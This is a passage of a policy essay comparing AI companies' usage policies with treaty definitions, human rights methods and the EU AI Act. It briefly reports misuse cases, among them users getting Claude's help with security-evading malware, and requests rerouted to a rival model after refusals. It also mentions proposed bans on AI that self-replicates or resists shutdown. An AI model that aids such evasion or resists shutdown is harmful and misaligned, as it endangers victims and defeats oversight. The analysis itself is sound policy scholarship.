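### From a threat report to a rule on computer intrusion

Computer intrusion is the clearest example of a category that grew out of misuse. The section on privacy and identity in Anthropic's June 2024 policy had two lines on it, one on gaining unauthorised access and one on violating the security of a system or device. Malware appeared elsewhere, in a clause about fraud.

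Anthropic's threat report of March 2025, *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude*, described two users whom these clauses fitted poorly. One tried to build a tool that would collect leaked passwords for internet-connected security cameras and use them to break in. The other had little technical skill, but with Claude's help moved from simple scripts to malware that could evade security software and keep long-term access to a victim's computer. Anthropic had not confirmed that either user had used these tools. A rule about unauthorised access applies only once someone enters a system, which happens after the malware has been written.

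The revision Anthropic announced that August gave computer compromise its own section. Neowin reports that the revision followed a threat report that had flagged malware and cyberattacks. One of the current section's eight clauses covers tools for persistent hidden access, which closely matches what the unskilled user was building.

The nearest treaty offence is illegal access. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, requires states to make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and "without right". The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains much the same offence.

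| Conduct | Illegal access under the Budapest Convention | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a flaw in someone else's system | Usually outside the offence until the person gets in | Prohibited without the owner's authorisation |
| Entering the system | A crime if intentional and without right; states may also require a dishonest purpose | Prohibited without authorisation, whatever the purpose |
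| Writing malware or a tool for attacking many systems | Outside this offence | Prohibited, apart from authorised security work |
| Testing a system's security | Lawful if the tester has the right to enter | Allowed on the user's own systems, with the owner's permission or within an official scheme for reporting flaws, if the law permits it |

The comparison somewhat favours the company, because illegal access is only one of the offences in the Budapest Convention. Others cover intercepting data, damaging systems, and making or distributing tools designed mainly for these crimes, with an exception for authorised testing. A company that adopted all of these offences as categories would cover most of what is in Anthropic's section.

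The treaty would give the company no guidance for cases where a model cannot verify whether a user has permission. Anthropic distinguishes requests with little legitimate use, such as developing ransomware, from requests that both defenders and attackers make, such as finding software flaws. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards. The program depends on checking who the customers are, which the company can do but a treaty body cannot.

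The new section took effect about six months after the date of the threat report, and Anthropic describes its policy updates as yearly. The company can close accounts and adjust its detection systems much sooner, so the claim that companies respond within weeks is truer of enforcement than of published categories.

The more detailed rule also did not prevent serious attacks. Anthropic later reported that suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

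### Capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits everyone from developing chemical or biological weapons. How much biology a particular model will discuss depends instead on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. For weapons, companies define this threshold by uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from the model.

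Suppose 2 in 100 trained biologists could complete a dangerous step using published papers and ordinary software, 3 in 100 with a weak model, and 20 in 100 with a strong one. The step is equally dangerous in each case, but the weak model adds 1 success per 100 biologists and the strong one adds 18, so a company could reasonably let the weak model discuss the subject and restrict the strong one.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes. This definition lets a government distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons programme, but it doesn't help a company decide whether a new model needs stricter safeguards than the last one, because it is the same for every model.

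Anthropic explains its decisions in terms of uplift. Its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and their safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company could not give the same assurance about its more recent models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions, including many with legitimate uses. One model may therefore answer a scientist's question that another refuses. In one case in the report, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models.

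Uplift is hard to define because the result depends on the comparison. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compared a novice using the model with one who had the tools available in 2021. If the comparison included every rival's latest model, each new release might appear to add very little, even as all of them became more dangerous. Anthropic's threat report instead uses "uplift" to mean the speed, scale and depth that AI added to an operation that has already happened. Companies, like states, can disagree about what a term means. They also need a definition of a biological weapon before they can measure uplift towards making one, and the convention already provides that definition.

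Thresholds also raise the question of liability. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of AI research. Its separate framework for complying with SB 53, a 2025 California law, adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation and other risks. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Because the developer would pay the fine and the UN would not, the developer has good reason to want wording it can carry out. But the same law defines the catastrophic risks that the framework must address, including expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons. Liability is therefore a stronger argument for company control over safeguards and tests than over the list of harms.

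A company's interest in protecting itself can also distort its rules. One of the three goals of OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate". A company with that goal may pay more attention to harms that could bring lawsuits or bad publicity than to equally serious harms that would not.

### Evidence, rival lists and deleted rules

If companies should write the categories because they have the best evidence, they should publish that evidence. Anthropic's current policy gives no reasons for most of its clauses. For example, it prohibits erotic chats without identifying the harm they do. The September threat report provides much more evidence on influence operations, surveillance and weapons, but Anthropic chose its cases as the most notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical. The cases prove that a kind of misuse exists, but they can't be used to estimate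 how common it is or how many harmless requests the rule will block.

Anthropic has fair reasons for withholding some details. It did not name the scientists in its biology cases, or their institutions, because it does not claim that they meant any harm. It also has outside experts test its safeguards in areas the policy covers. These tests can reveal a safeguard that fails, but they are less useful for deciding whether a category belongs in the policy.

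Another difficulty is that companies' lists vary widely, as Klyman's count of restrictions suggests. If observed misuse determined the categories, companies with similar users should arrive at similar rules. Some of the variation reflects different products, since companies whose models can make pictures need more detailed rules about them. A man in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news also had Claude write prompts for pictures. He probably took the prompts to another company's model, because Claude could not generate images.

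Other differences let users turn to a less strict company. The developer of the platform for virologists set it up to send a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's stricter safeguards may have changed where the work was done without preventing it. The companies respond by sharing intelligence. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and gave its findings about the virologists' platform to the other AI companies affected. Sharing intelligence helps the companies catch known offenders but doesn't make their rules consistent.

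Finally, a company can delete a rule as easily as it can add one. According to Rijo, Anthropic's November 2026 revision removed a ban on targeting voters with messages based on their personal profiles, and dropped automatically published news from the uses that require human review. The policy still prohibits deceptive political content, and Anthropic says it has refined its political rules in every version. OpenAI argues more generally that publishing rules constrains a company because it must make any change explicit. Publication let Rijo spot the deletions, but it gave no say to the voters whom campaigns may now target, while Anthropic lists customer feedback among the reasons for its updates.

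Anthropic's revision of Claude's constitution showed that borrowing a category from an intergovernmental institution does not make it harder for a company to delete. Deleting it would be harder only if the company had also given someone outside it the power to object.

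## The case for partial borrowing and for new international categories

A company can draw its policy from more than one source. It could copy the treaty definition of genocide, write its own rule on malware, and still believe that states should define manipulation by chatbots. In some proposals for partial borrowing, companies would borrow only definitions that are already settled. In others, they would borrow a method for ranking harms and leave the list of harms open. In the most ambitious, states would write new categories for AI, which companies could then adopt.

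### Settled definitions

The most modest proposal is for companies to adopt the international definitions of genocide, torture, human trafficking and child sexual abuse material, and write the other categories themselves. Almost no government defends these acts, so a company that borrows the definitions does not take sides in a current dispute.

A definition is reasonably settled if most states have joined the treaty that contains it, later treaties repeat it, and courts have applied it often enough to answer the hard questions. The definition of genocide easily meets this standard. More than 150 states have joined the 1948 convention, the statute of the International Criminal Court copies its definition almost word for word, and international tribunals have convicted people of the crime. States still argue bitterly over which massacres were genocide, but they use the same list of five acts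 and the same intent requirement.

The other three definitions are less settled at the edges, and some of those edges matter a good deal to an AI company:

- The 1984 Convention against Torture covers severe pain that someone inflicts deliberately, for a purpose such as getting information, with at least the acquiescence of a public official. The International Criminal Court's statute drops the official. A kidnapper who asks a chatbot how to hurt a hostage until he gives up his bank PIN is not planning torture under the convention, so a company would want the court's version.
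- The UN's 2000 protocol on trafficking requires an act such as recruiting or transporting someone, a means such as force or deception, and the purpose of exploitation. If the victim is a child, no such means is necessary. The drafters could not agree on how to treat prostitution, and left that to national law.
- A protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, also from 2000, covers depictions "by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity. The UN cybercrime convention of 2024 lets states limit the offence to material showing an existing person. The law is therefore least settled on pictures of children who do not exist, which an image model can produce in any number.

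Someone has to decide which definitions count as settled, and a company that makes this decision itself can base it on whether it likes the result. For example, a company that shared the US government's view of surveillance abroad could class that part of the right to privacy as disputed. The best reply is that the company should publish its rule for choosing definitions before applying it. The rule might be to borrow any definition that appears in a treaty with at least 150 parties and is repeated in a later treaty, and to explain each change to the wording. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the company had followed the rule.

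This kind of borrowing has a small benefit. Companies already prohibit these acts, so the definitions would mostly help with borderline cases and make different companies' rules more alike.

### Ranking harms by severity

The UN Guiding Principles contain a method for ranking harms that does not depend on any list of them. They define a harm's severity by its scale (how serious it is for the victim), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability (how limited the ability is to restore victims to their previous situation). Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make irremediable.

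Suppose a chatbot gives 500,000 people the wrong tax deadline, and an image tool turns a photograph of one schoolchild into a sexual picture. The tax error has a larger scope, but each person loses only a small, refundable fine. The picture should take priority because it gravely harms the child and nobody can recall the copies. Under UN guidance on the Principles, a harm can be severe on one criterion alone, but there is no formula for weighing the criteria against each other.

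BSR, a consultancy whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, applied this method to the whole industry in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). The assessment drew on interviews, published research and BSR's own unpublished assessments of particular products. It used the main human rights treaties and labour conventions to identify six areas of risk: equality, access to information, privacy, bodily integrity, freedom of thought, and economic, social and cultural rights.

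For each risk, BSR traced what different businesses might do or fail to do. For sexual images made from photographs of real children, a data supplier may leave abuse material in the training set, and the developer may not test the model against determined attempts. The maker of the app may not filter prompts, and the business that runs it may offer no way to report an image. BSR therefore identifies several places to act besides the person who types the request, who is the main target of a list of prohibited uses.

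Ranking the harms worked less well. BSR concedes that the number of people affected will almost always be very large, that seriousness and remediability vary with the context, and that likelihood is not very informative for such a broad subject. These criteria therefore cannot put the harms in order. BSR chose its six areas based on its experience with earlier assessments and did not rank them.

Human rights are also odd headings for a usage policy. BSR puts sexual images of children under privacy, alongside leaked bank details. It puts cyberattacks under economic, social and cultural rights because they can damage property. A company would do better to borrow BSR's questions than its headings.

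BSR's Principle 11 would restrict companies more than a ranking does, because it bars them from ignoring a product's harms on the grounds that the product also has benefits. If a chatbot teaches a million people first aid, its developer must still address the cases in which it helps someone hurt another person. When two rights conflict, BSR tries to protect both as fully as possible, using tests of necessity and proportionality much like those in Article 19.

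### Headlines about Springfield, Ohio

The method is easier to apply to a single task. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), working at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the criteria into measurements in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*. Under their framework, an evaluator chooses a task that could affect people's rights in a particular setting, designs metrics for scale, scope and likelihood, and then judges what the numbers mean for each right. The metrics leave out remediability because it depends on who is using the model and whether they can correct a mistake.

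The researchers tested this on political news. In a September 2024 presidential debate, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers had five models write headlines for 14 news articles about the claim, using 12 versions of the prompt. They labelled 120 of the headlines by hand and used keywords to classify the rest.

The researchers measured the risk to access to information by checking whether each headline corrected the claim. Of the headlines, 53.3% said it was false, 28.2% cast doubt on it indirectly and 18.5% did neither. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the fewest uncorrected (13.8%) and Llama 4 Maverick the most (24.8%). They measured scope by counting how many uncorrected headlines named Haitians, immigrants or migrants. Claude's did so most often (72.8%) and GPT-4o's least often (51.9%).

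Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude's better record on correction came with a greater risk to the group concerned, but their own figures suggest otherwise. About 10% of all Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity (72.8% of 13.8%). Even if Llama's uncorrected headlines mentioned ethnicity only at GPT-4o's lower rate, the figure for Llama would be about 13%, so a Haitian reader would have seen more of these headlines from Llama.

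For freedom of thought, the researchers measured whether a model's headline was more partisan than the original. Significant amplification occurred in 3.0% of cases, and a reversal of the political slant in 0.2%. They then rated the overall risk to each right:

| Factor | Access to information | Freedom of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Medium: the falsehood matters, but headlines seldom repeated it verbatim | High: people need information to think for themselves |
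| Scope | High: uncorrected headlines often named the group | Medium: few headlines changed slant, but many mentioned identity |
| Likelihood | Medium: based on the share of uncorrected headlines | High: no specific reason given |
| Remediability | Limited: many people see a headline and never the correction | Limited: first impressions are hard to change |

The way the researchers turned their numbers into ratings is weak. They set no threshold in advance for "medium" or "high", and a high likelihood rating for freedom of thought is hard to reconcile with shifts in slant of 3.0% and 0.2%. That rating must rest largely on how often the models added references to ethnicity. The measurements are also rough. The keyword method matched the human labels about 79% of the time, and one example of an uncorrected headline only reported that the mayor of another Ohio town was managing a growing Haitian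 population.

Still, the study found a kind of harm that usage policies are poorly suited to catching. A journalist who asks for a headline is not misusing the model, and no category of prohibited use would cover the request. A company that asked whom a headline could hurt, and how badly, might notice the problem and train the model to correct the claim.

Critics of the method can fairly say that a company ranking its own harms can choose convenient tasks and generous cut-offs. Raman and colleagues warn that organisations could use the framework for public relations and change nothing. They answer that structured measurements let outsiders see and contest the company's judgement. Outsiders can do so only if the company publishes the measurements, as the Berkeley researchers did. The method also needs a list of rights to start from, so it reduces a company's dependence on international texts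 without ending it.

### An international AI bill of rights

Yuval Shany, a law professor and former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, thinks that the texts themselves need additions. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of* Human Rights, argues that existing rights cover many of the harms AI can do, but not all of them, and often without enough detail. Recent AI instruments do not fill the gap. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, asks states to ensure "adequate transparency" without saying much about what that involves, while the EU's AI Act goes into technical detail without always identifying the right at stake. Shany wants something in between, as specific as an article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and proposes seven rights:

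| Proposed right | What it would cover | Examples of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Affordable and safe systems, with a choice between them where possible | Budgets, and restrictions on especially risky uses |
| Privacy | Every stage from data collection to outputs, including inferences about sensitive traits | Public benefit can justify some uses of data, but not surveillance for social scoring |
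| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | Direct and indirect discrimination, with testing for unequal results | Reasonable distinctions based on objective criteria |
| Transparency and explainability | Notice that AI is in use, and fuller disclosure when the stakes are high | Intellectual property, and what is technically possible |
| Freedom from algorithmic manipulation | Deceiving people or exploiting their biases and vulnerabilities | Trivial advertising, or nudges to stop smoking |
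| A human decision and human interaction | Important decisions on matters such as immigration, welfare, jobs and credit | Routine matters such as parking tickets |
| Accountability for harm | Assessment before launch, a way to complain and a remedy | Protection from liability for developers who follow best practice, if victims have another route to compensation |

Several of these could become harm categories fairly directly. A company could prohibit customers from using its model to exploit a person's vulnerabilities, and use Shany's two questions, about the means and the harm, to distinguish this from ordinary persuasion. The right of access is different because companies would be expected to justify withholding a model. It could apply, for instance, to a developer that does not offer its products in certain countries.

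Shany recommends starting with soft law. Participants in the four consultations he held broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely, and that any treaty would be heavily diluted. Some who had helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention recalled that its drafters dropped a detailed list of rights because states would not have agreed to it. A declaration would be easier, and could lead to binding law later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, led to two binding covenants, although these were not adopted until 18 years later.

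Some human rights lawyers worry that new rights would weaken the old ones. One fear is inflation, in which each new right makes every right count for less. Another is that asking for a new right amounts to admitting it does not yet exist. A company accused of manipulating its users could cite the proposal as evidence that no current standard forbids what it did.

Shany replies that the list would add to existing law without displacing any of it, and that most of the new rights build on old ones. This is a good answer to the worry about rights inflation, since human rights law has grown this way before, as with the convention on disability. It is less convincing on manipulation. The covenant's right to hold opinions without interference allows no exceptions, whereas Shany's right against manipulation could be balanced against other interests. Shany thinks this is necessary because the absolute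 right covers only near-total control of a person's thoughts. But lawyers who read the absolute right more broadly have reason to fear that companies would prefer the newer, weaker rule. The text would need an explicit statement that it does not narrow the covenant.

Participants also disagreed about who should develop the law. Some preferred to let courts and scholars extend existing rights case by case. Shany objects that judges and experts have less democratic authority than representative bodies, and that their interpretations have stretched rights such as privacy until their limits are unclear.

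### Red lines and incident definitions

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on enforceable AI prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, backed it at launch. The call leaves the choice of prohibitions to governments, but its supporting material suggests some, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and on systems that people cannot shut down. Unlike OpenAI's red lines, these prohibitions would bind every developer in the countries that agreed to them.

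The main objection is that the signatories agree on the need for limits but have left the hard part, the wording, to others. A ban on self-replication might or might not cover an AI agent that starts a second copy of itself on a server its user has rented, and a company would need to know which before it could train a model on the rule. The organisers reply that states managed to negotiate treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it is a mixed precedent for a call that includes robust enforcement.

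The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, took on a smaller task in May 2024 when it published definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or to a breach of human rights or certain legal protections. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The ShinyHunters theft of login tokens would probably count as an incident, because AI agents carried out most of it. The tool for breaking into security cameras looks more like a hazard, unless someone used it.

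These definitions are very broad. They include indirect harm to human rights, so even a misleading headline might qualify, and if a company reported everything, the serious cases would be hard to find. The OECD partly addresses this by defining serious incidents separately, and governments can limit any reporting duty to those incidents. The definitions would not determine what a model should refuse, but companies could use them to compare what went wrong.

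### Guterres's call for a global framework

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted countries to share an understanding of emerging risks and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026) adds that he called for common terminology and comparable evaluations, while accepting that no single model would suit every country.

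These proposals do not yet include a list of harms. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes the UN chief's suggested starting point as safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his remarks to the Security Council the next day. He called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and said accountability must reach the companies that build them, pointing to aviation and medicine, where governments hold manufacturers to account.

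The timetable looks optimistic. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres asked states to begin discussions, and that he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to complete them. The United States may also prefer a different approach. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. The summit's own call to action mostly sought investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries.

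Supporters can answer that shared terms require much less agreement than shared prohibitions. Two governments that disagree about what a chatbot may say on politics could still use the same definition of a serious incident, and the OECD has already written one they could start from.

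## What company policies and international categories each cover

Common terms would be most useful where companies and states now describe the same harm differently. Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, largely match international texts on the gravest crimes. Beyond those crimes, they prohibit some things that international law permits or even protects, and omit some that it condemns.

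Several of the harms OpenAI rules out appear only in the Model Spec, so a reader needs both of the company's documents to see them all. The red lines compared here come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz found them unchanged a year later.

### Fifteen harms compared

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nearest international text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide, war crimes, torture, forced labour | Not named, though a ban on facilitating any violence covers most cases | Named in the red lines | Genocide Convention, International Criminal Court statute, Convention against Torture, Forced Labour Convention |
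| Human trafficking | Named, alongside prostitution | Named in the red lines only | Trafficking protocol of 2000, which leaves prostitution to national law |
| Terrorism | Bans promoting or materially supporting it, without a definition | Bans it, without a definition | Security Council lists and treaties on particular acts, but no agreed general definition |
| Hatred | Bans promoting it, and bans discrimination on eight named grounds | Usage policy names only "hate-based violence"; the Model Spec covers hateful content | ICCPR Article 20(2), on three grounds |
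| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Bans making, acquiring or using them, and making an agent deadlier | Bans developing, procuring or using them | Treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons outright, and nuclear weapons for most states |
| Conventional weapons | Bans designing or making them, and arming drones | Bans developing, procuring or using them | Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers |
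| Child sexual abuse | Bans abuse material, grooming and sexualised fiction about minors | Bans abuse material, grooming and underage sexual roleplay | Protocol of 2000 to the Convention on the Rights of the Child |
| Suicide and self-harm | Bans promotion, methods and advice on hiding it | Bans promotion and facilitation | WHO classification and advice to journalists, with no prohibition |
| Eating disorders and body shaming | Bans promoting or encouraging either | Bans promoting disordered eating, and bans body shaming of minors | WHO diagnoses of eating disorders |
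| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent, and building tools for it | Bans unauthorised monitoring and profiling; a red line covers mass surveillance | ICCPR Article 17, on arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy |
| Social scoring | Bans scoring people's trustworthiness without notice or consent | Bans classifying people by behaviour or traits | One sentence in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation |
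| False information | Bans misleading claims about people, events, health, science and elections | Bans deceit, fraud and impersonation | No general ban; Article 19 limits what states may prohibit |
| Sexual content about consenting adults | Bans explicit content and erotic chats | No general ban in the usage policy | A 1923 treaty on obscene publications |
| Training another model on outputs | Bans it without permission | Bans it for competing models | None |
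| Cruelty to models | Bans it if sustained and needless | None | None |

The companies restrict conventional weapons much more than international law does. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates exports of small arms, tanks and warplanes but does not prohibit making them. A firm that makes hunting rifles would break both companies' policies if it used their models to design a new rifle. Anthropic says its rules do not exclude whole industries, so the firm could still use Claude for its payroll.

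Anthropic's clause on trafficking also covers prostitution. It is under a heading about illegal activity but lacks the word "illegally", which opens the drugs clause just above it. A licensed German brothel that asked Claude for a staff rota might therefore break the policy without breaking German law.

OpenAI's usage policy prohibits "political campaigning", which international law protects. The ban also covers lobbying and appears in the same list as fraud and election interference. Article 25 of the ICCPR gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, and the Human Rights Committee says that right requires the freedom to campaign for election. On its face, OpenAI's rule would stop a volunteer from using ChatGPT to write a leaflet for a council candidate. The same part of the policy forbids interfering with people's exercise of their human rights. Anthropic prohibits deceptive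 political content but not honest campaigning, so its policy is closer to the ICCPR on this point.

Both companies can also lift some of their restrictions. Anthropic may adapt its rules in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants exceptions to approved partners case by case. The Convention against Torture allows no exceptions to its ban on torture, even in war. A company's published usage policy therefore describes the limits on ordinary customers, but a ministry of defence may be working under different terms.

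Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is much shorter than Anthropic's but covers most of the same harms. It bans sexually explicit content, hate speech, tracking people without their consent and misleading claims about elections or health. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. A historian seeking examples of wartime propaganda can cite that exception. Anthropic's exceptions are narrower. For example, its rule on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction.

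### Treaty terms in OpenAI's red lines

OpenAI's red lines include genocide, torture, forced labour, crimes against humanity, war crimes, human trafficking and persecution. The scope of some of these terms is unclear without the treaties' definitions.

The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as involuntary work done under threat of a penalty. It exempts compulsory military service. It also exempts prison work after a conviction, if a public authority supervises the work and does not hire the prisoners out to private companies. The exemption probably covers a prison governor who asks ChatGPT to schedule shifts in the prison laundry, but it does not cover one who asks for help leasing prisoners to a private farm. A model trained only on the words "forced labor" could easily refuse both requests or help with both.

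A UN definition would also bring chemical weapons under OpenAI's red lines, which name only "cyber, biological or nuclear weapons", with weapons of mass destruction as the example. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with future weapons of comparable destructive effect. Under that definition, the red line covers nerve gas. OpenAI's usage policy already prohibits chemical weapons expressly, but OpenAI can grant exceptions to that policy, whereas it says its red lines apply in every deployment.

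Using the International Criminal Court's definition of persecution would narrow OpenAI's red line. The court's statute requires a severe deprivation of fundamental rights because of a group's identity, in connection with another crime in the statute. A landlord who turns away one family for being Muslim is discriminating but is not committing this crime. OpenAI may well want its red line to apply before conduct is serious enough to prosecute under the statute, in which case it would need its own definition.

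### Wording from the EU AI Act

The companies' clauses on biometrics and scoring are much closer to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists the AI practices the EU prohibits, than to any UN text. The first eight prohibitions in Article 5 began to apply on 2 February 2025, and all of them have some counterpart in the two policies.

| Practice | Article 5 of the AI Act | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
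| Manipulation | Bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Bans manipulating or deceiving people | Bans the same three kinds of technique, without requiring significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Covers age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again with significant harm | Bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Names the same grounds, without requiring significant harm |
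| Social scoring | Bans scores that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Bans the classification itself | Bans scoring without notice or consent |
| Predicting crime | Bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Bans the same, and keeps the word "solely" | Bans predictive policing in general |
| Facial recognition databases | Bans building them by untargeted scraping | Bans them without the "data subject" consenting | Bans collecting biometric data without permission |
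| Inferring emotions | Applies at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Uses the same settings and exceptions | Applies in any setting, with the same exceptions |
| Biometric categorisation | Bans inferring six kinds of sensitive trait | Bans inferring "sensitive attributes" | Lists the same six kinds |
| Live biometric identification | Bans police use in public places, with exceptions | Bans it in public spaces | Bans facial recognition used to track people without consent |

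Some wording in company policies matches EU law too closely to be chance. Anthropic's list of sensitive traits has the same six entries as the EU AI Act's, in the same order, and shares phrases such as "religious or philosophical beliefs". Anthropic's clause on emotion refers to a "natural person", the EU's legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. OpenAI uses "data subject", the term in EU privacy law for the person the data describes.

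The timing also suggests that the clauses came from the Act. OpenAI's changelog records an update on 29 January 2025 to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before Article 5 began to apply, though the entry does not name the Act. The October version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) contained the biometric, scoring, emotion and crime-prediction clauses in their present wording. In its February 2025 guidelines on Article 5, the European Commission expects providers to rule out prohibited practices in their terms of use, so a company that sells in Europe had good reason to copy the Act's list.

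UNESCO opposed social scoring and mass surveillance in its 2021 Recommendation, well before the EU finished its AI Act. OpenAI's red lines also use the term "mass surveillance", but nothing in either company's social scoring clause could have come only from UNESCO. UNESCO did not define social scoring, though, so companies had little to copy. The AI Act was both enforceable and more detailed, and two policies are too few to show which of these explains the companies' wording. Binding law seems to have shaped these clauses' wording more than UN texts have. US law has similarly influenced child protection. It requires online providers to report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and OpenAI's policy promises to do so.

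Some of the EU's wording came from an intergovernmental treaty. In 1981 the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU, adopted a data protection convention with special safeguards for information about racial origin, political opinions, religious or other beliefs, health and sexual life. EU privacy law took up and extended that list, and the AI Act borrowed from the EU's version. An international category can therefore enter a company's usage policy through legislation, even if the company never consulted the treaty.

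The companies also changed what they copied, usually by dropping conditions. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and bans it only at work and in education. Anthropic's clause contains neither limit. Article 5 doesn't prohibit a shop from using Claude to find the angriest emails in its complaints inbox, but Anthropic's clause may, because the shop could be building a system to "infer emotions of a natural person". Anthropic probably didn't mean to ban this, and including the Act's definition would have made that clear.

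### Protected groups

Anthropic's clause on discrimination names race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability, and the word "including" means the list is not exhaustive. The clause covers more grounds than Article 20(2) of the ICCPR, which lists three.

International law as a whole recognises all the grounds that Anthropic lists, but it does not require states to ban hateful incitement on all of them. Article 26 of the same covenant requires equal protection without discrimination on any ground, and its examples include sex, language, political opinion, property and birth. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee interpreted "sex" in the covenant to include sexual orientation. The committee that oversees the UN's racial discrimination treaty has interpreted "descent" in that treaty to include caste, and a 2006 convention covers disability.

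Article 26 of the covenant also lists some characteristics that Anthropic does not, such as political opinion. If a landlord asks Claude for an advertisement that turns away supporters of one political party, whether Anthropic's policy covers the request depends on how Anthropic reads "including". Chinese guidance for generative AI services, the source of the 31 risks that Klyman describes, includes discrimination by region and occupation, which appear in neither Anthropic's list nor Article 26.

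OpenAI's usage policy does not list protected groups and mentions hatred only in connection with violence. Article 20(2) covers incitement to discrimination even when no violence is involved, such as a campaign urging shops not to serve Roma customers. OpenAI relies on the Model Spec's rule on hateful content to cover such incitement. A model could therefore refuse to write the campaign even though the user had broken no clearly stated rule.

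### AIR 2024 and the UN's ten rights

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. They collected 16 company policies and eight government policies (two EU laws, a US executive order and five Chinese regulations and standards). They extracted the risks named in each document, merged those that meant the same thing, and sorted the results into a hierarchy. It has four top-level groups, covering system and operational risks, content safety, society, and legal rights, and 314 detailed categories at the lowest level.

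That number overstates the variety of harms because the taxonomy counts many combinations separately. For example, it lists discrimination once for each protected characteristic and privacy violations once for each kind of data. Klyman's own count of 127 restrictions used different documents and divided the restrictions differently, so we can't conclude from the two totals that the number of harms grew.

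AIR 2024 found both overlaps and discrepancies between the governments' lists and the companies'. One discrepancy concerns work. The paper has four categories on disempowering workers: undermining their rights, worsening the quality of jobs, encouraging undue surveillance and causing harmful disruption to the labour force. These closely follow President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Only surveillance has a clear counterpart in the current Anthropic and OpenAI policies.

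AIR 2024 is a useful baseline for what companies and three large jurisdictions covered in 2024, but it did not compare companies with the UN. The B-Tech Project, through which the UN Human Rights Office applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies, provides the closest UN equivalent. Its 2023 taxonomy of risks from generative AI uses ten headings:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm
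- equality before the law and protection against discrimination
- property
- privacy
- freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion
- freedom of expression and access to information
- taking part in public affairs
- work and gaining a living
- the rights of the child
- culture, art and science

Most of the companies' rules fit under these headings. Rules on weapons, torture, harassment and self-harm belong under the first, while rules on fraud and computer intrusion can come under property or privacy. The policies contain little on work and cultural life, so those headings match the rules least well.

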